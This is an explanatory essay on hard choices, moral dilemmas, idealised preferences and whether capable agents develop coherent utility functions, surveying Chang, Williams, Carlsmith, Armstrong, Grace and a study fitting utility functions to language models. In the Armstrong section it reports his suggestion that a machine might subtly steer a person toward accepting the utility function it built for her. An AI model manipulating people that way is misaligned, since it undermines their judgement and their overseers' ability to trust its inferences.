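Chang describes the difference in value between two options by whether it favours one of them and whether it is zero. If going is better than staying, the difference favours going and is greater than zero. If the two are equally good, it favours neither and is zero. Options are on a par if the difference favours neither but is greater than zero. She thinks this is possible because values differ in quality as well as quantity. The sorbet and the pie are about as delicious as each other, but in such different ways that the difference between them is greater than between two bowls of the same sorbet.

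Parity is not transitive. The pie with cream is on a par with the sorbet, and the sorbet is on a par with the plain pie, but the pie with cream is better than the plain one. The small-improvement test reveals only this pattern, so it cannot by itself distinguish parity from incomparability.

In a 2002 article, Chang argued for comparability by small steps, which we can illustrate with the student's possible futures. Staying is better than the office in Algiers, so the two are comparable. Each later future is only slightly more useful than the one before, and such a small change seems unable to make two comparable options incomparable. Staying should therefore be comparable with every future in the row, including those in the middle. But similar reasoning fails in an ancient puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a single grain is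 not a heap. Chang has to explain why reasoning by small steps is safe for comparability.

### Creating a reason by committing to one side

The student has no preference between his options, and both are maximal, whether they are on a par or incomparable. Chang's account differs from Raz's mainly in what it allows him to do next. She distinguishes given reasons, such as his mother's despair, from reasons that people create by an act of will. In Chang's *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, a man called Harry is $50 short for a Broadway ticket. You may have no reason to give him the money if he is a stranger, but you may well have one if he is your child or your lover. Chang thinks that committing yourself to someone can itself create such reasons.

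Chang applies this to hard choices. When the given reasons for two options are on a par, an agent can commit herself to some feature of one option, which then becomes a further reason to choose it. The student could commit himself to his mother's needs. They were already a given reason to stay, but his commitment would make them a further reason, and he might then have most reason to stay. Another student in the same position could commit himself to the fight against the occupation and have most reason to go. Neither would be making a mistake, and Chang thinks people partly make themselves who they are by choosing in this way.

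Unlike a promise, such a commitment doesn't need anyone else's acceptance, and the agent can drop it a moment later. The given reasons also limit what it can do, so the student can't create sufficient reason for murder by committing himself to it. Chang regards this limit as an advantage over Kantian theories on which the will is the only source of reasons, because it is hard to explain on those theories why someone could not will herself a reason to kill. She also disagrees with Sartre, who held that there are no values before we choose.

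Chang argues that commitments create reasons. She first claims that we cannot explain commitment in terms of beliefs, desires, intentions or plans, because it involves willing something to be a reason. She then argues that anyone who wills this presupposes that it can succeed, just as someone who gives a new word a meaning presupposes that she can. Finally, she thinks it implausible that an independent principle supplies a reason whenever we commit, the way the principle of keeping promises supplies one whenever we promise. So if commitments change our reasons, they are themselves the source of the new ones.

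A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that commitments change our reasons, because people can presuppose that something works when it never does, as people who cast spells do. Chang, in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, acknowledges that the power to create reasons by willing seems mysterious, and argues that neither social practices nor human interests can adequately explain it.

Chang's objection to Raz also applies to her own account. The mother's needs count in the original comparison and then count again after the student has committed himself. Chang can answer that the second reason has a new source, which did not exist when the student first compared the options. But Raz could say that wanting the pear played no part in the first comparison either. Chang changes the choice by bringing in a commitment as much as Raz does by bringing in a want. Her account is therefore better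 than his only if committing oneself is an exercise of reason in a way that acting on a want is not.

### Whether commitment is reasoning

Committing oneself to an option can turn a conflict into a preference, but it does not reveal which option is better. If the student's reasons favoured committing himself to his mother, they would already favour staying, and the options would not be on a par. Two people could therefore start with the same beliefs, values and options, reason without error, and end up with opposite preferences.

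A follower of Hume would say that the student has only changed what he wants. Chang replies that being rational includes creating reasons as well as recognising them, so a student who commits himself is still acting as a rational agent. The dispute is partly about what to call reasoning, but also about whether a student who commits himself is better justified than one who tosses a coin. If commitments create no reasons, even a sincere commitment leaves him no better justified.

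Even so, the two students may behave differently later. Suppose both stay at home, one because he has committed himself to his mother and the other because his coin came up heads. A month later, the Free French offer each of them a slightly more useful post. The student who tossed the coin still has the same gap, so he may well go. The committed student prefers to stay and can explain why he refuses. Chang also describes people who drift into an option because it is the easiest or will please their parents, without committing themselves to it. She says law schools are full of people who drifted there, but she thinks drifting is rational because it goes against no given reason.

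This difference lasts only as long as the commitment. The accountant could commit herself to the circus, then lose heart and commit herself to accountancy again at a lower salary. On Chang's account, she would have had a reason for each move, yet she would end up worse off. Chang distinguishes commitment from what decision theorists call resolute choice, in which an earlier plan binds the agent later. An agent who wants to avoid such losses therefore needs something besides commitment, such as Thornley's rule about options she has already turned down.

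One commitment does not produce a single ranking either. The student's commitment to his mother's needs may also lead him to turn down a job in a distant city, but it may not help him decide whether to become a doctor or a teacher. He may later commit himself to a wife or a political cause and find that his commitments clash. If his reasons are on a par again, he will have to make a further commitment, and nothing guarantees that the resulting preferences will fit together.

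Wang agrees with Chang that people can often resolve hard choices by deliberating, but he does not think they always need to. For example, he cannot rank a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, against one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. He thinks tossing a coin would be entirely appropriate for that choice, but often would not be in a case like the student's. On his reading, Chang would find something wrong with the coin toss even for the holiday.

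### Why Wang doubts that machines should do the same

Wang argues that AI agents would still be unable to form a new preference by deliberating (the Resolution Problem) even if engineers solved the Identification Problem and the agents could recognise a hard choice. Engineers can easily program a system to pick at random or apply fixed weights, but the choice would be just as hard for the system. To resolve it, the system would have to revise its own objectives, as people do when they reconsider their priorities. Wang thinks no existing system can do this.

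Some systems already modify the rules they use to score their own results. Wang does not think this is enough, because people design the higher-level procedure that governs the changes, and do so for their own purposes. He presents the gap between these systems and human beings as a fact, based on expert opinion, and does not claim to prove it. The procedure's origin is weak evidence of such a gap, since people also learn from parents and teachers how to revise their aims. His point about purposes is stronger, because most adults do not revise their aims to serve whoever brought them up.

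Even if engineers could build such a system, Wang is unsure that they should. A machine that can change its objectives may adopt ones that conflict with what people want. Resolving a hard choice requires only limited changes, but he thinks it could be difficult to set a boundary between these and full autonomy. The machine's decisions might also become harder to explain, because its objectives would no longer be fixed. And people may want to make some choices between values themselves, even if a machine could make them.

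Instead of resolving a hard choice itself, a machine could defer to a human or choose at random. Chang thinks it should stop and wait for a human decision. Wang replies that this would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car, and might cause accidents if the car handed over control too often. Choosing at random is fast, uses few resources and is perhaps fair. Wang thinks its main drawback is that it breaks the causal link between the machine's internal states and its actions, because a machine could be held accountable for a hard choice only if it had resolved the choice itself. He admits that most philosophers doubt that machines can be accountable, and he reaches no overall verdict. The accountability argument for machine autonomy is fairly weak, because the people who built a machine to choose at random would still be answerable for building it that way.

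### Whether the student does wrong whichever he chooses

Wang remarks that if Sartre's student had easily formed a preference, we would think something was wrong with him. He might have overlooked how closely the options compare, or felt too little for whichever side he was about to fail. These explanations correspond to two questions that people often confuse: whether the options can be ranked, and whether the agent does wrong whatever he does. In a moral dilemma, strong moral reasons support both acts, but philosophers who believe in "genuine" dilemmas also claim that the acts available to an agent can all be wrong.

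A choice can be a moral dilemma even when its options are equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* discusses the case of Sophie, whom a guard forces to choose which of her two children will live. If she refuses, he will have both killed. She has an equally strong reason to save each child, and both reasons come from the same moral principle. Saving one child may be exactly as good as saving the other, in which case an ordinary utility function could assign the two options equal numbers. But she would still have an obligation to the child she does not choose.

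Greenspan (1983) discusses a less extreme example from the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus, in which a doctor has two patients in equal need and cannot save both. Greenspan agrees with Marcus that the problem is not merely a lack of knowledge, since the doctor could face it without being uncertain about anything. Suppose treatment would give each patient an 80 per cent chance of survival. If one patient's chance rose to 81 per cent, the doctor might have a reason to treat that patient first, and the options would no longer be tied. But the other patient would need help as badly as before and would have done nothing to weaken their claim. If the doctor was in a genuine dilemma before the change, it is hard to see how one percentage point could have ended it.

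The reverse is also possible. Wang can't rank Lisbon against Barcelona, but he wrongs nobody by going to either.

#### What remains after the choice

Bernard Williams argued in a 1965 paper that conflicts of obligation resemble conflicts between desires more than conflicts between beliefs. Someone who discovers that two of her beliefs contradict each other has a reason to think that one is false, and once she has rejected it, she has nothing to regret. When two of her desires conflict, the one she decides not to act on may remain, and she may regret what she missed. Williams thought that an obligation can also remain when someone acts on a conflicting one. In Aeschylus's play, Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail to Troy. Even if he was right that he had to do it, he still violated an obligation to her.

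The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams* reports that Williams drew this contrast in general terms: rationality requires people to see conflicts between their beliefs as ultimately eliminable, but does not require them to see ethical conflicts that way. If he is right, the student could rank going above staying and still owe something to his mother. He might have to write to her, provide for her or ask her to forgive him. He could use the ranking to decide what to do, but it would not show that he had met all his obligations.

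Fives (2024), in *Moral Obligation as a Conclusive Reason*, objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why someone should regret not acting on a reason that another reason has defeated. A shopper who buys the better of two coats need not regret leaving the other. Williams's defenders can reply that the mother still has a claim on her son even if someone else has a stronger one. But this assumes that a defeated claim is still an obligation, which is what the dispute is about.

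Marcus argues that dilemmas do not show moral principles to be inconsistent. She defines a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them. Her example is a card game whose rules are that black beats red and high beats low. Two players turn over cards from a shuffled pack. If one turns over a red ace and the other a black two, the rules conflict. But with a different shuffle, the players might finish the game without any conflict, so the rules are consistent in her sense.

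Similarly, "care for your mother" and "fight for your country" conflict only because of the war and the family's misfortunes. The student can hold both principles without contradicting himself. Marcus adds that people should arrange their lives to avoid such conflicts. Greenspan presents this as a second-order principle that, on Marcus's view, saves the moral code from being deficient as a guide to action. This principle would help someone about to make two promises she might not be able to keep together. It comes too late to help the student, who did not start the war or cause his brother's death. Consistent principles can therefore still leave someone without knowing what to do.

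#### The case against genuine dilemmas

Critics of genuine dilemmas can accept Marcus's definition and still argue that a person's final obligations can't conflict. Suppose the student ought to go and also ought to stay. If a person with two obligations ought to fulfill both, then the student ought to both go and stay. But he can't do both, and no one can have an obligation to do the impossible. So at least one of the supposed obligations is not real.

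Williams rejected the inference from "ought to do each" to "ought to do both", which logicians call agglomeration. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, defends Williams's description of moral conflict but finds his rejection of agglomeration too crude because it rules out every use of the inference. If a student ought to write to his mother and ought to pay his rent, it seems to follow that he ought to do both. Beirlaen therefore allows agglomeration provided it respects the principle that "ought" implies "can".

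Another argument against genuine dilemmas applies even if agglomeration is restricted. If the student ought to go, and going requires not staying, then it seems that he ought not to stay. But by assumption he also ought to stay, so staying would be both obligatory and forbidden. A defender of genuine dilemmas must either accept this or deny that people ought to do whatever is necessary to meet their obligations.

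The critics also have a point that "ought" is meant to guide action. The student wants to know what to do, and he can't learn that from "you ought to go and you ought to stay." The critics can accept that he has strong reasons on both sides and reserve the word "obligation" for what those reasons require in the end. If one reason outweighs the other, he ought to act on it. If neither does, because of a tie or a gap, he is obliged to do one or the other. A doctor who saves either of two equally needy patients has therefore done everything morality requires.

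Critics can explain why the doctor may still feel terrible about the patient who died. A careful driver who hits a child who ran into the road will feel terrible too, and we would think less of him if he did not, although he did nothing wrong. The doctor can grieve in the same way, and owes the patient's family an explanation. This weakens Williams's argument, because regret no longer proves wrongdoing. But the comparison isn't perfect, since the driver did not choose to hit anyone, whereas the doctor knowingly left a patient without help.

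The two sides could agree about every act open to the doctor, which patient to treat first and how the doctor should feel afterwards, and still disagree about whether the doctor had wronged the patient who died. No ranking of the options could settle that disagreement. The student would also gain little guidance if the critics were right. If neither of his reasons outweighs the other, he is only obliged to do one of the two things, go or stay, which he already knew when he asked Sartre for advice.

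## What longer and better-informed reflection would settle

Sartre's student had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, and he didn't know how useful he would be or how she would cope if he left. With that knowledge and years to think, he might have formed a preference. Many philosophers define what a person ought to want by this kind of improvement, which they call idealisation. They start with her present wants and ask what she would prefer if she had more information and time and made no errors of reasoning. If she would then rank every pair of options, her present conflicts come only from limits on her knowledge, time and reasoning.

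Even Hume accepted that people lose some wants when they discover a factual mistake. Philosophers also hope that idealisation will resolve conflicts in which the person has all her facts right, but they disagree about what idealisation should involve.

### Different ways to improve an agent

John Rawls described the method of reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with the moral judgements she is most confident of and looks for general principles that would explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she revises whichever she finds less convincing, and continues until they all fit together. In the wide version, she also considers rival principles and the arguments for them. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects did something similar on a small scale when they changed a lottery choice or dropped an axiom.

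A person can reach this equilibrium without ranking everything. After years of thought, the woman who could not compare accountancy with clowning might be confident that neither career is better for her, and accept a principle that allows for such cases. Her views would fit together, so the method would give her no reason to rank the two careers.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a test for desires rather than moral judgements. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant information to mind. Someone who has disliked dogs since one bit her in childhood might lose the dislike by dwelling on how rarely dogs bite. The philosopher Allan Gibbard objected that bringing information vividly to mind can also corrupt people. An honest official who has never dwelt on what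 bribes could buy might start taking them if he did, and it would be odd to conclude that he should take them.

In a 1986 article, Peter Railton distinguished the informed self from the person it advises. He described a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and longs for milk, but is dehydrated and would be made worse by it. If Lonnie were fully informed and reasoned without error, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead. For Railton, what is good for someone is what their informed self would want them to want in their actual position. This works for Lonnie because all his wants are aimed at getting better. It may not help Sartre's student, who, as Wang argued, could be just as torn if he knew all the consequences.

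Michael Smith held in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that a person has a reason to do something only if all fully rational people would want it done in her circumstances, and that fully rational people would converge on the same desires. They would converge partly by making their desires more systematic, as Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium does for moral judgements. Smith pointed to the agreement that moral argument has already produced, for example about slavery. His critics reply that a person could be coherent and fully informed and still want something monstrous.

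Even if Smith is right, convergence does not guarantee a complete ranking, because all fully rational people might agree that neither of the student's options is better. A complete ranking also does not require convergence, since two people could each rank everything and disagree about all of it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, proposed in 2004 that a powerful machine should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". The machine would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. Yudkowsky allowed that these wishes might differ between people, and that even one person's wishes might conflict. The machine would act only where the wishes agreed strongly enough, so it could work with an incomplete ranking. The ranking would be complete only if extrapolation removed every disagreement.

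### Lives that one person cannot compare

On a full-information account such as Brandt's or Railton's, the improved person has to know what each possible life would be like for her. David Sobel argued in 1994 that she could not learn enough from descriptions, because some features of a life can be known only by living it. Living each life in turn would not solve the problem, because one life can change how she experiences the next. A monk who has never left his monastery, for example, may love his days there partly because he knows nothing else, and someone who had already spent ten years as a rock star could not experience those days as he does.

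Sobel considered a way around this, in which she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all her memories at the end. She would then remember loving the monastery as a monk and loving the stage as a star. But she would still need a standpoint from which to compare the two lives, which neither the monk nor the star could provide.

Connie Rosati added in 1995 that the improved person would need incompatible traits. That person may have to be placid to appreciate a quiet life and love risk to appreciate a dangerous one. If she judges every life with one temperament, the choice of temperament may decide the result. Rosati also asked why actual people should take advice from someone so unlike them.

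Defenders of idealisation can answer that useful comparisons rarely require first-hand experience of each option. Parents give good advice about careers they have never had, by combining what others tell them with memories of similar experiences. This is a good defence of idealisation as a source of advice, but a weaker defence of a ranking of all options, because the hardest comparisons are between lives that would turn someone into very different people. A defender could also say that if someone cannot appreciate two lives from any single standpoint, neither is better for her, but this would leave gaps in even the ideal ranking.

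### How the order of reflection can decide the result

Suppose a woman has saved $10,000 and would love to buy a piano with it. She could instead give it to a charity that saves children's lives abroad. When she reflects, she accepts any argument she finds plausible unless its conclusion contradicts a principle she has already accepted. She is about to hear two arguments.

The argument from distance is that a woman would ruin an expensive coat to save a child drowning in front of her, and distance makes no moral difference, so saving a child anywhere takes priority over her own projects. The argument from projects is that if strangers' needs always came first, she would have no room for music or anything else that makes her life her own, so she may put her projects ahead of the needs of distant strangers.

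If she hears the argument from distance first, she accepts it and ranks the donation above the piano. She then rejects the argument from projects because it contradicts the principle she has adopted. If she hears the argument from projects first, she accepts it, ranks the piano above the donation because she wants the piano more, and rejects the argument from distance. Either way, she knows the same facts, has heard the same arguments and has followed her own rule. Her final views are consistent in both cases, but the rankings are opposite.

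A defender of idealisation will say that her rule is bad, and that a better reasoner would hear both arguments before accepting either. But she would then face three claims that cannot all be true: that she must save the nearby child, that she may buy the piano, and that there is no moral difference between the cases. Giving up any one of them restores consistency. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a man in this position who would give up the third, but someone else could just as consistently give up the second.

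The defender could also run the reflection in every reasonable order and keep only the preferences that never change. Both versions of the woman would rather buy the piano or make the donation than lose the money in the street, so those preferences survive, but the piano and the donation remain unranked. This method works like a set of utility functions that must all agree, and it gives a complete ranking only if every order of reflection produces the same one.

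Carlsmith argues that reasonable people can disagree about which changes count as improvements, and that this is a deeper problem than the order of arguments. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. After reading it, she would think it had shown her a more compelling way to live, but for now she considers it brainwashing. Full information seems to include the novel. On the accounts he criticises, what she should value simply is whatever she would value after ideal reflection, so there is no independent truth about her values to show whether the novel improved or corrupted her.

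Carlsmith also imagines an improved version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This improved self wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines, for reasons no human could understand. Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies. His improved self calls that a terrible mistake, and Carlsmith cannot tell whether it has seen something precious or gone astray.

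He considers three ways to pick the right procedure. The first specifies it without consulting the person's own attitudes, for instance as full information, but this leaves open how she should acquire the information and how acquiring it may change her. The second uses her present attitudes to judge which changes are improvements. Those attitudes may not give a definite answer, and it is unclear why her opinions about procedures should have more authority than her ordinary wants. The third uses her idealised attitudes, which is circular because those attitudes depend on the procedure she has followed. If she has avoided the novel, for example, she may approve of avoiding it, even though she would approve of reading it if she had read it.

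Carlsmith concludes that a person can choose which of her hypothetical selves to trust, but that those selves cannot choose for her. His view is close to Chang's account of commitment, although he does not claim that the choice creates a reason.

A more modest defence of idealisation survives these objections. A person can improve her judgement in small steps she already approves of, such as sleeping before deciding, checking her facts and talking to friends who disagree with her. Almost everyone trusts a rested judgement more than an exhausted one, and such steps may end many conflicts. They become less useful once she has corrected the obvious faults, because the value of the remaining steps, such as reading the novel, is itself in dispute.

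### Philosophers' judgements after a pause for thought

If reflection makes judgements depend less on the route taken to reach them, changing the order of questions should sway people trained in reflection less than others. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects.

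Each participant judged two versions of the trolley problem in random order. In Switch, someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one. The other version was either Push, in which someone pushes a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person there. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

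Half of the participants were told to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of the case. They also had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 for the other participants. The table combines results from both halves and both kinds of graduate.

| Measure | Switch came first | Switch came second |
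|---|---|---|
| Average rating of Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Rated Push and Switch the same | 24% | 45% |
| Rated Drop and Switch the same | 46% | 70% |

Philosophers were about as sensitive to order as other graduates. The instructions to reflect did not detectably reduce the effect of order either, although the sample was large enough to reveal even a small reduction in how far order shifted the ratings. The instructions did change people's answers, apparently by making them think harder. Only 39 per cent of those who received them rated their two cases the same, compared with 54 per cent of the rest.

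Schwitzgebel and Cushman attribute the pattern to unstable judgements about Switch, which people tend to match to their earlier judgements. Someone who has just condemned pushing the hiker may rate Switch more harshly to treat similar cases alike. If so, the wish to be consistent helps produce the order effect, as it did for the woman with the piano.

Participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease was expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saved nobody. Among philosophers, 32 per cent chose the gamble when the first problem they saw described how many people would be saved, and 79 per cent when it described the same outcomes by how many would die. The figures for other graduates were 43 and 83 per cent. Those who claimed expertise on such framing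 effects were no less affected by the wording.

One possible defence is that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better than it looks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, because the wording had less effect in the second problem people saw, although the phrases meant the same as before.

Whether the order of cases affects general principles also matters for reflective equilibrium, because people use these principles to correct their judgements about cases. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2012) found that order substantially changed which principles philosophers later endorsed. The 2015 experiment did not repeat this result for the doctrine of double effect, on which harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. Philosophers endorsed the doctrine 59 per cent of the time when Switch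 came first and 62 per cent when it came second. The evidence that order affects principles is therefore weaker than the evidence that it affects judgements about cases. Later studies have confirmed the effect on cases, according to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

A minute or two of thought is far from ideal reflection. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found their result surprising, and they still doubt that the order of trolley cases would change the judgments of a philosopher who had written about them at length. The experiment gives good evidence that training and a short pause are not enough to prevent order effects, but it can't show what years of reflection would do.

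### Deliberation that stresses one value

Reflection often adds no facts. A person may simply pay more attention to something she already knew, such as the long-term effects of a purchase. Ertemel (2026), in *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation*, models how this can change her ranking of options. The model has two value dimensions, Now and Hereafter, which he names for a distinction in Islamic economics. They could equally be private gain and the good of others. Each dimension has a fixed ranking of the options. The person also has an overall ranking before she deliberates and another afterwards.

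Ertemel's main assumption is that if deliberation stresses the Hereafter and reverses a person's choice between two options, the new choice must be better for the Hereafter. Deliberation need not reverse any choice. A household with money to spare might buy a new car and give little to charity (A), buy a used car and give more (B), or keep its old car and give the most (C). A is best for Now and C is best for the Hereafter. Suppose the household at first ranks B first, A second and C third.

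Deliberation won't reverse the household's preference for B over A, because B is also better for the Hereafter. It may reverse the preferences for B over C and for A over C. The ranking after deliberation may therefore be B, A, C; B, C, A; or C, B, A. The household may keep choosing B or switch to C, but it won't choose A. If further deliberation keeps stressing the Hereafter, a household that has switched to C will never return to B.

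Ertemel proves that the assumptions determine a single ranking only if every option the person originally preferred was at least as good on the stressed dimension, in which case deliberation changes nothing. Where the two dimensions conflict in a way that could change the ranking, several rankings remain possible, and the model includes no threshold at which a gain for the Hereafter outweighs a loss for Now.

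The model also assumes that the person has a complete ranking both before and after she deliberates, so it can't show that deliberation creates one. It is still useful as a test of whether someone's changes of mind are consistent with her paying more attention to one value. Ertemel presents no data, so nobody yet knows how often real changes of mind would pass.

### Why behaviour does not reveal what to idealise

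Idealisation removes a person's errors and keeps her wants, so whoever carries it out has to tell them apart. Suppose a woman praises everything her friends write, however bad. Three explanations fit everything she does: she cares about kindness and acts on it, she cares about honesty but loses her nerve every time, or she wants to hurt her friends but is so inept that she always does the opposite.

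Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They describe a person's wants by a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation. A planner p represents how she reasons, faults included. It turns a reward function into a policy π, which specifies what she does in every situation. A planner and a reward function together explain her behaviour if

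p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true. The proof takes one line, because one can choose a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Watching the woman for longer would not help, since the theorem holds even if the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and show that some absurd explanations of a person's behavior are about as simple as any explanation can be. One is that the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. Another is that the person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and so never makes a mistake.

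Simplicity can't even separate her wants from their opposites. For any planner p, one can define a reversed planner −p that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

If a good explanation of a person's behavior is that she wants to be kind and is fairly good at it, another explanation is almost as short: she wants to be cruel and is equally bad at it.

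These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which any chosen explanation is short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the explanation most people would accept is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify exactly how strong each bias is.

People guess each other's wants all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasoning well. They call these normative assumptions and hold that nobody can learn them from observed behaviour alone. Such assumptions also vary between people. For example, Slovic and Tversky's subjects disagreed about which lottery choices were rational.

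Looking inside an agent can help show what it wants. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. She calls his bet. She may trust the odds and want his money, or she may think his confidence means he has that pair and want to flatter him by letting him win. If she were a computer program, one could see whether it estimated her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it called when that chance was high or low. But one would have to know what each part of the program represented, which is much harder to work out for a human brain.

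### Building a utility function from conflicting wants

Stuart Armstrong's own proposal accepts that someone has to supply these assumptions. According to the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), an AI system would do most of the inferring of what a person wants, but its builders would provide the assumptions and definitions, the method of learning preferences and the process for combining them.

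Armstrong starts from what he calls partial preferences, which are comparisons in a person's own mental model of the world between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. They are often inconsistent. Some are about other preferences, as when someone wishes she cared less about money. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* summarises the next stage as sorting the partial preferences by level and combining them from the top down, starting with preferences about preferences. Each level can change how the system handles the level below. The result is a utility function over whole histories of the world.

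The number of levels of preference a system considers can decide the outcome. Suppose a woman's liking for wine in the evening has a weight of 5 and her wish to wake with a clear head has a weight of 4. She would rather her liking for wine counted for less, so the system halves its weight to 2.5, and the clear head wins. But her wish to discount the wine comes mostly from guilt, and she dislikes letting guilt govern her. If the system also counts that dislike and reduces the weight by only a tenth, to 4.5, the wine wins. Her wants are the same in both cases, but the builder has allowed for one more level in the second.

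Armstrong's method always returns a single utility function because it has a default way of combining preferences, which the person's higher-level preferences can then adjust. He aims for an adequate function that avoids disasters, rather than a uniquely correct one. Whoever builds the function has to make several choices that the person's preferences don't determine.

| What the builder must decide | Example |
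|---|---|
| Which mental states count as preferences | Whether a passing envious thought counts |
| What counts as an error | Whether someone who wants to date a man because she wrongly thinks he would make her happy wants him or happiness |
| How to extend a preference to new cases | Whether a wish for people to be happy covers digital minds |
| How much each preference weighs | Wine against a clear head |
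| How far higher-level preferences can go | Whether a wish for simple values may delete the complicated ones |
| Which moment to use | Whether to start from her wants today or those she will have in ten years |

Extending preferences to new cases may be the hardest part. One critic asked how ordinary machine learning could take someone's wish for pleasant experiences and work out which physical systems have experiences at all. Armstrong agreed that it could not yet do this. His later work is on how to extend a concept sensibly beyond the situations in which someone learned it, which he discusses in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. His examples include the concept of mass after the discovery of relativity and whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog. A person could extend a concept in more than one sensible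 way, and each way could give her a different utility function.

Armstrong speaks of synthesising a utility function rather than discovering one. A commentator on the proposal pointed out that once the builder has specified a model of the person and a procedure, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the answer against. The person might still object. Armstrong expects that if a machine told her what her true preferences were, she would probably insist they were slightly different. He has suggested that if the function seemed safe enough, the machine might subtly steer her towards accepting it. Her later agreement would then not be evidence that the function had been right for her.

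## Whether more capable reasoners have more coherent preferences

Armstrong's builders would impose a single ranking on a person's wants from outside. Some writers on AI expect a capable enough agent to develop one without outside intervention. An agent can reason well and still have conflicting wants, but more capable agents might tend to be more consistent. Writers on this question call preferences coherent when they are consistent enough to fit a utility function.

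### Pressure towards coherence

Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that avoidable losses push agents towards coherence. An agent that finds it is wasting money may change its own preferences. Its designers, or a process that selects for success, may remove the inconsistency, or coherent agents may outcompete the others. In one of her examples, a software assistant with inconsistent preferences pays an extra dollar a week for a gym membership no better than the original, so both the assistant and its owner have a reason to change those preferences.

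Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, had objected that coherence rules out no behaviour, since any agent might want to do exactly what it does. Grace answers that an agent may still have conflicting preferences, however an observer interprets its behaviour. She compares two parked cars, only one of which holds a couple in conflict. The couple in the first car are happy to sit there. In the second, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and the car stays parked because neither will give way.

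*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021), written mainly by Grace, lists what an agent would need to make its preferences coherent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its preferences, the likely loss must be large enough to be worth the trouble, and the agent must want to avoid that loss. Grace does not know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. People still violate the independence axiom in Allais's problem, so hundreds of thousands of years of evolution and culture have not made them coherent.

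The pressure should also be weaker on gaps in preferences than on cycles, because an agent can avoid money pumps without closing its gaps. Grace imagines a creature with no settled view on whether to trade between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one, and expects it to end up valuing a red ball at exactly twelve blue ones. But valuing it at eleven or fourteen would protect the creature from money pumps just as well, so the pressure doesn't explain why it would choose twelve.

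Human lives also give reason to doubt that more capable reasoners have more coherent preferences. People become more capable by studying, earning money and making useful friends. They make their wants more consistent by thinking about what they have wanted over the years or by trying different ways of living. The two compete for time, and someone who spent her life making her wants consistent might achieve little else. Those who think capability and coherence go together can reply that long, complicated tasks demand consistency, since nobody can build a bridge while changing her mind every week about where it should go. But an engineer can be consistent about the bridge without being able to rank building bridges against raising children. The analogy with humans is also imperfect for AI systems, because their developers make most of the changes to them.

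### Fitting a utility function to a language model

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, for coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They then presented the outcomes in pairs, asked which one the model would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They repeated questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

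They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which adds random noise to the value of each option, as the usual model of people's mistakes does. Each outcome's utility has a mean μ and a variance σ², and the probability that the language model chooses x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

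The table shows how the results changed with capability, which Mazeika and colleagues measured by scores on a test of general knowledge.

| Property | What the researchers measured | Result in more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | How decisively the model chose between outcomes | More decisive |
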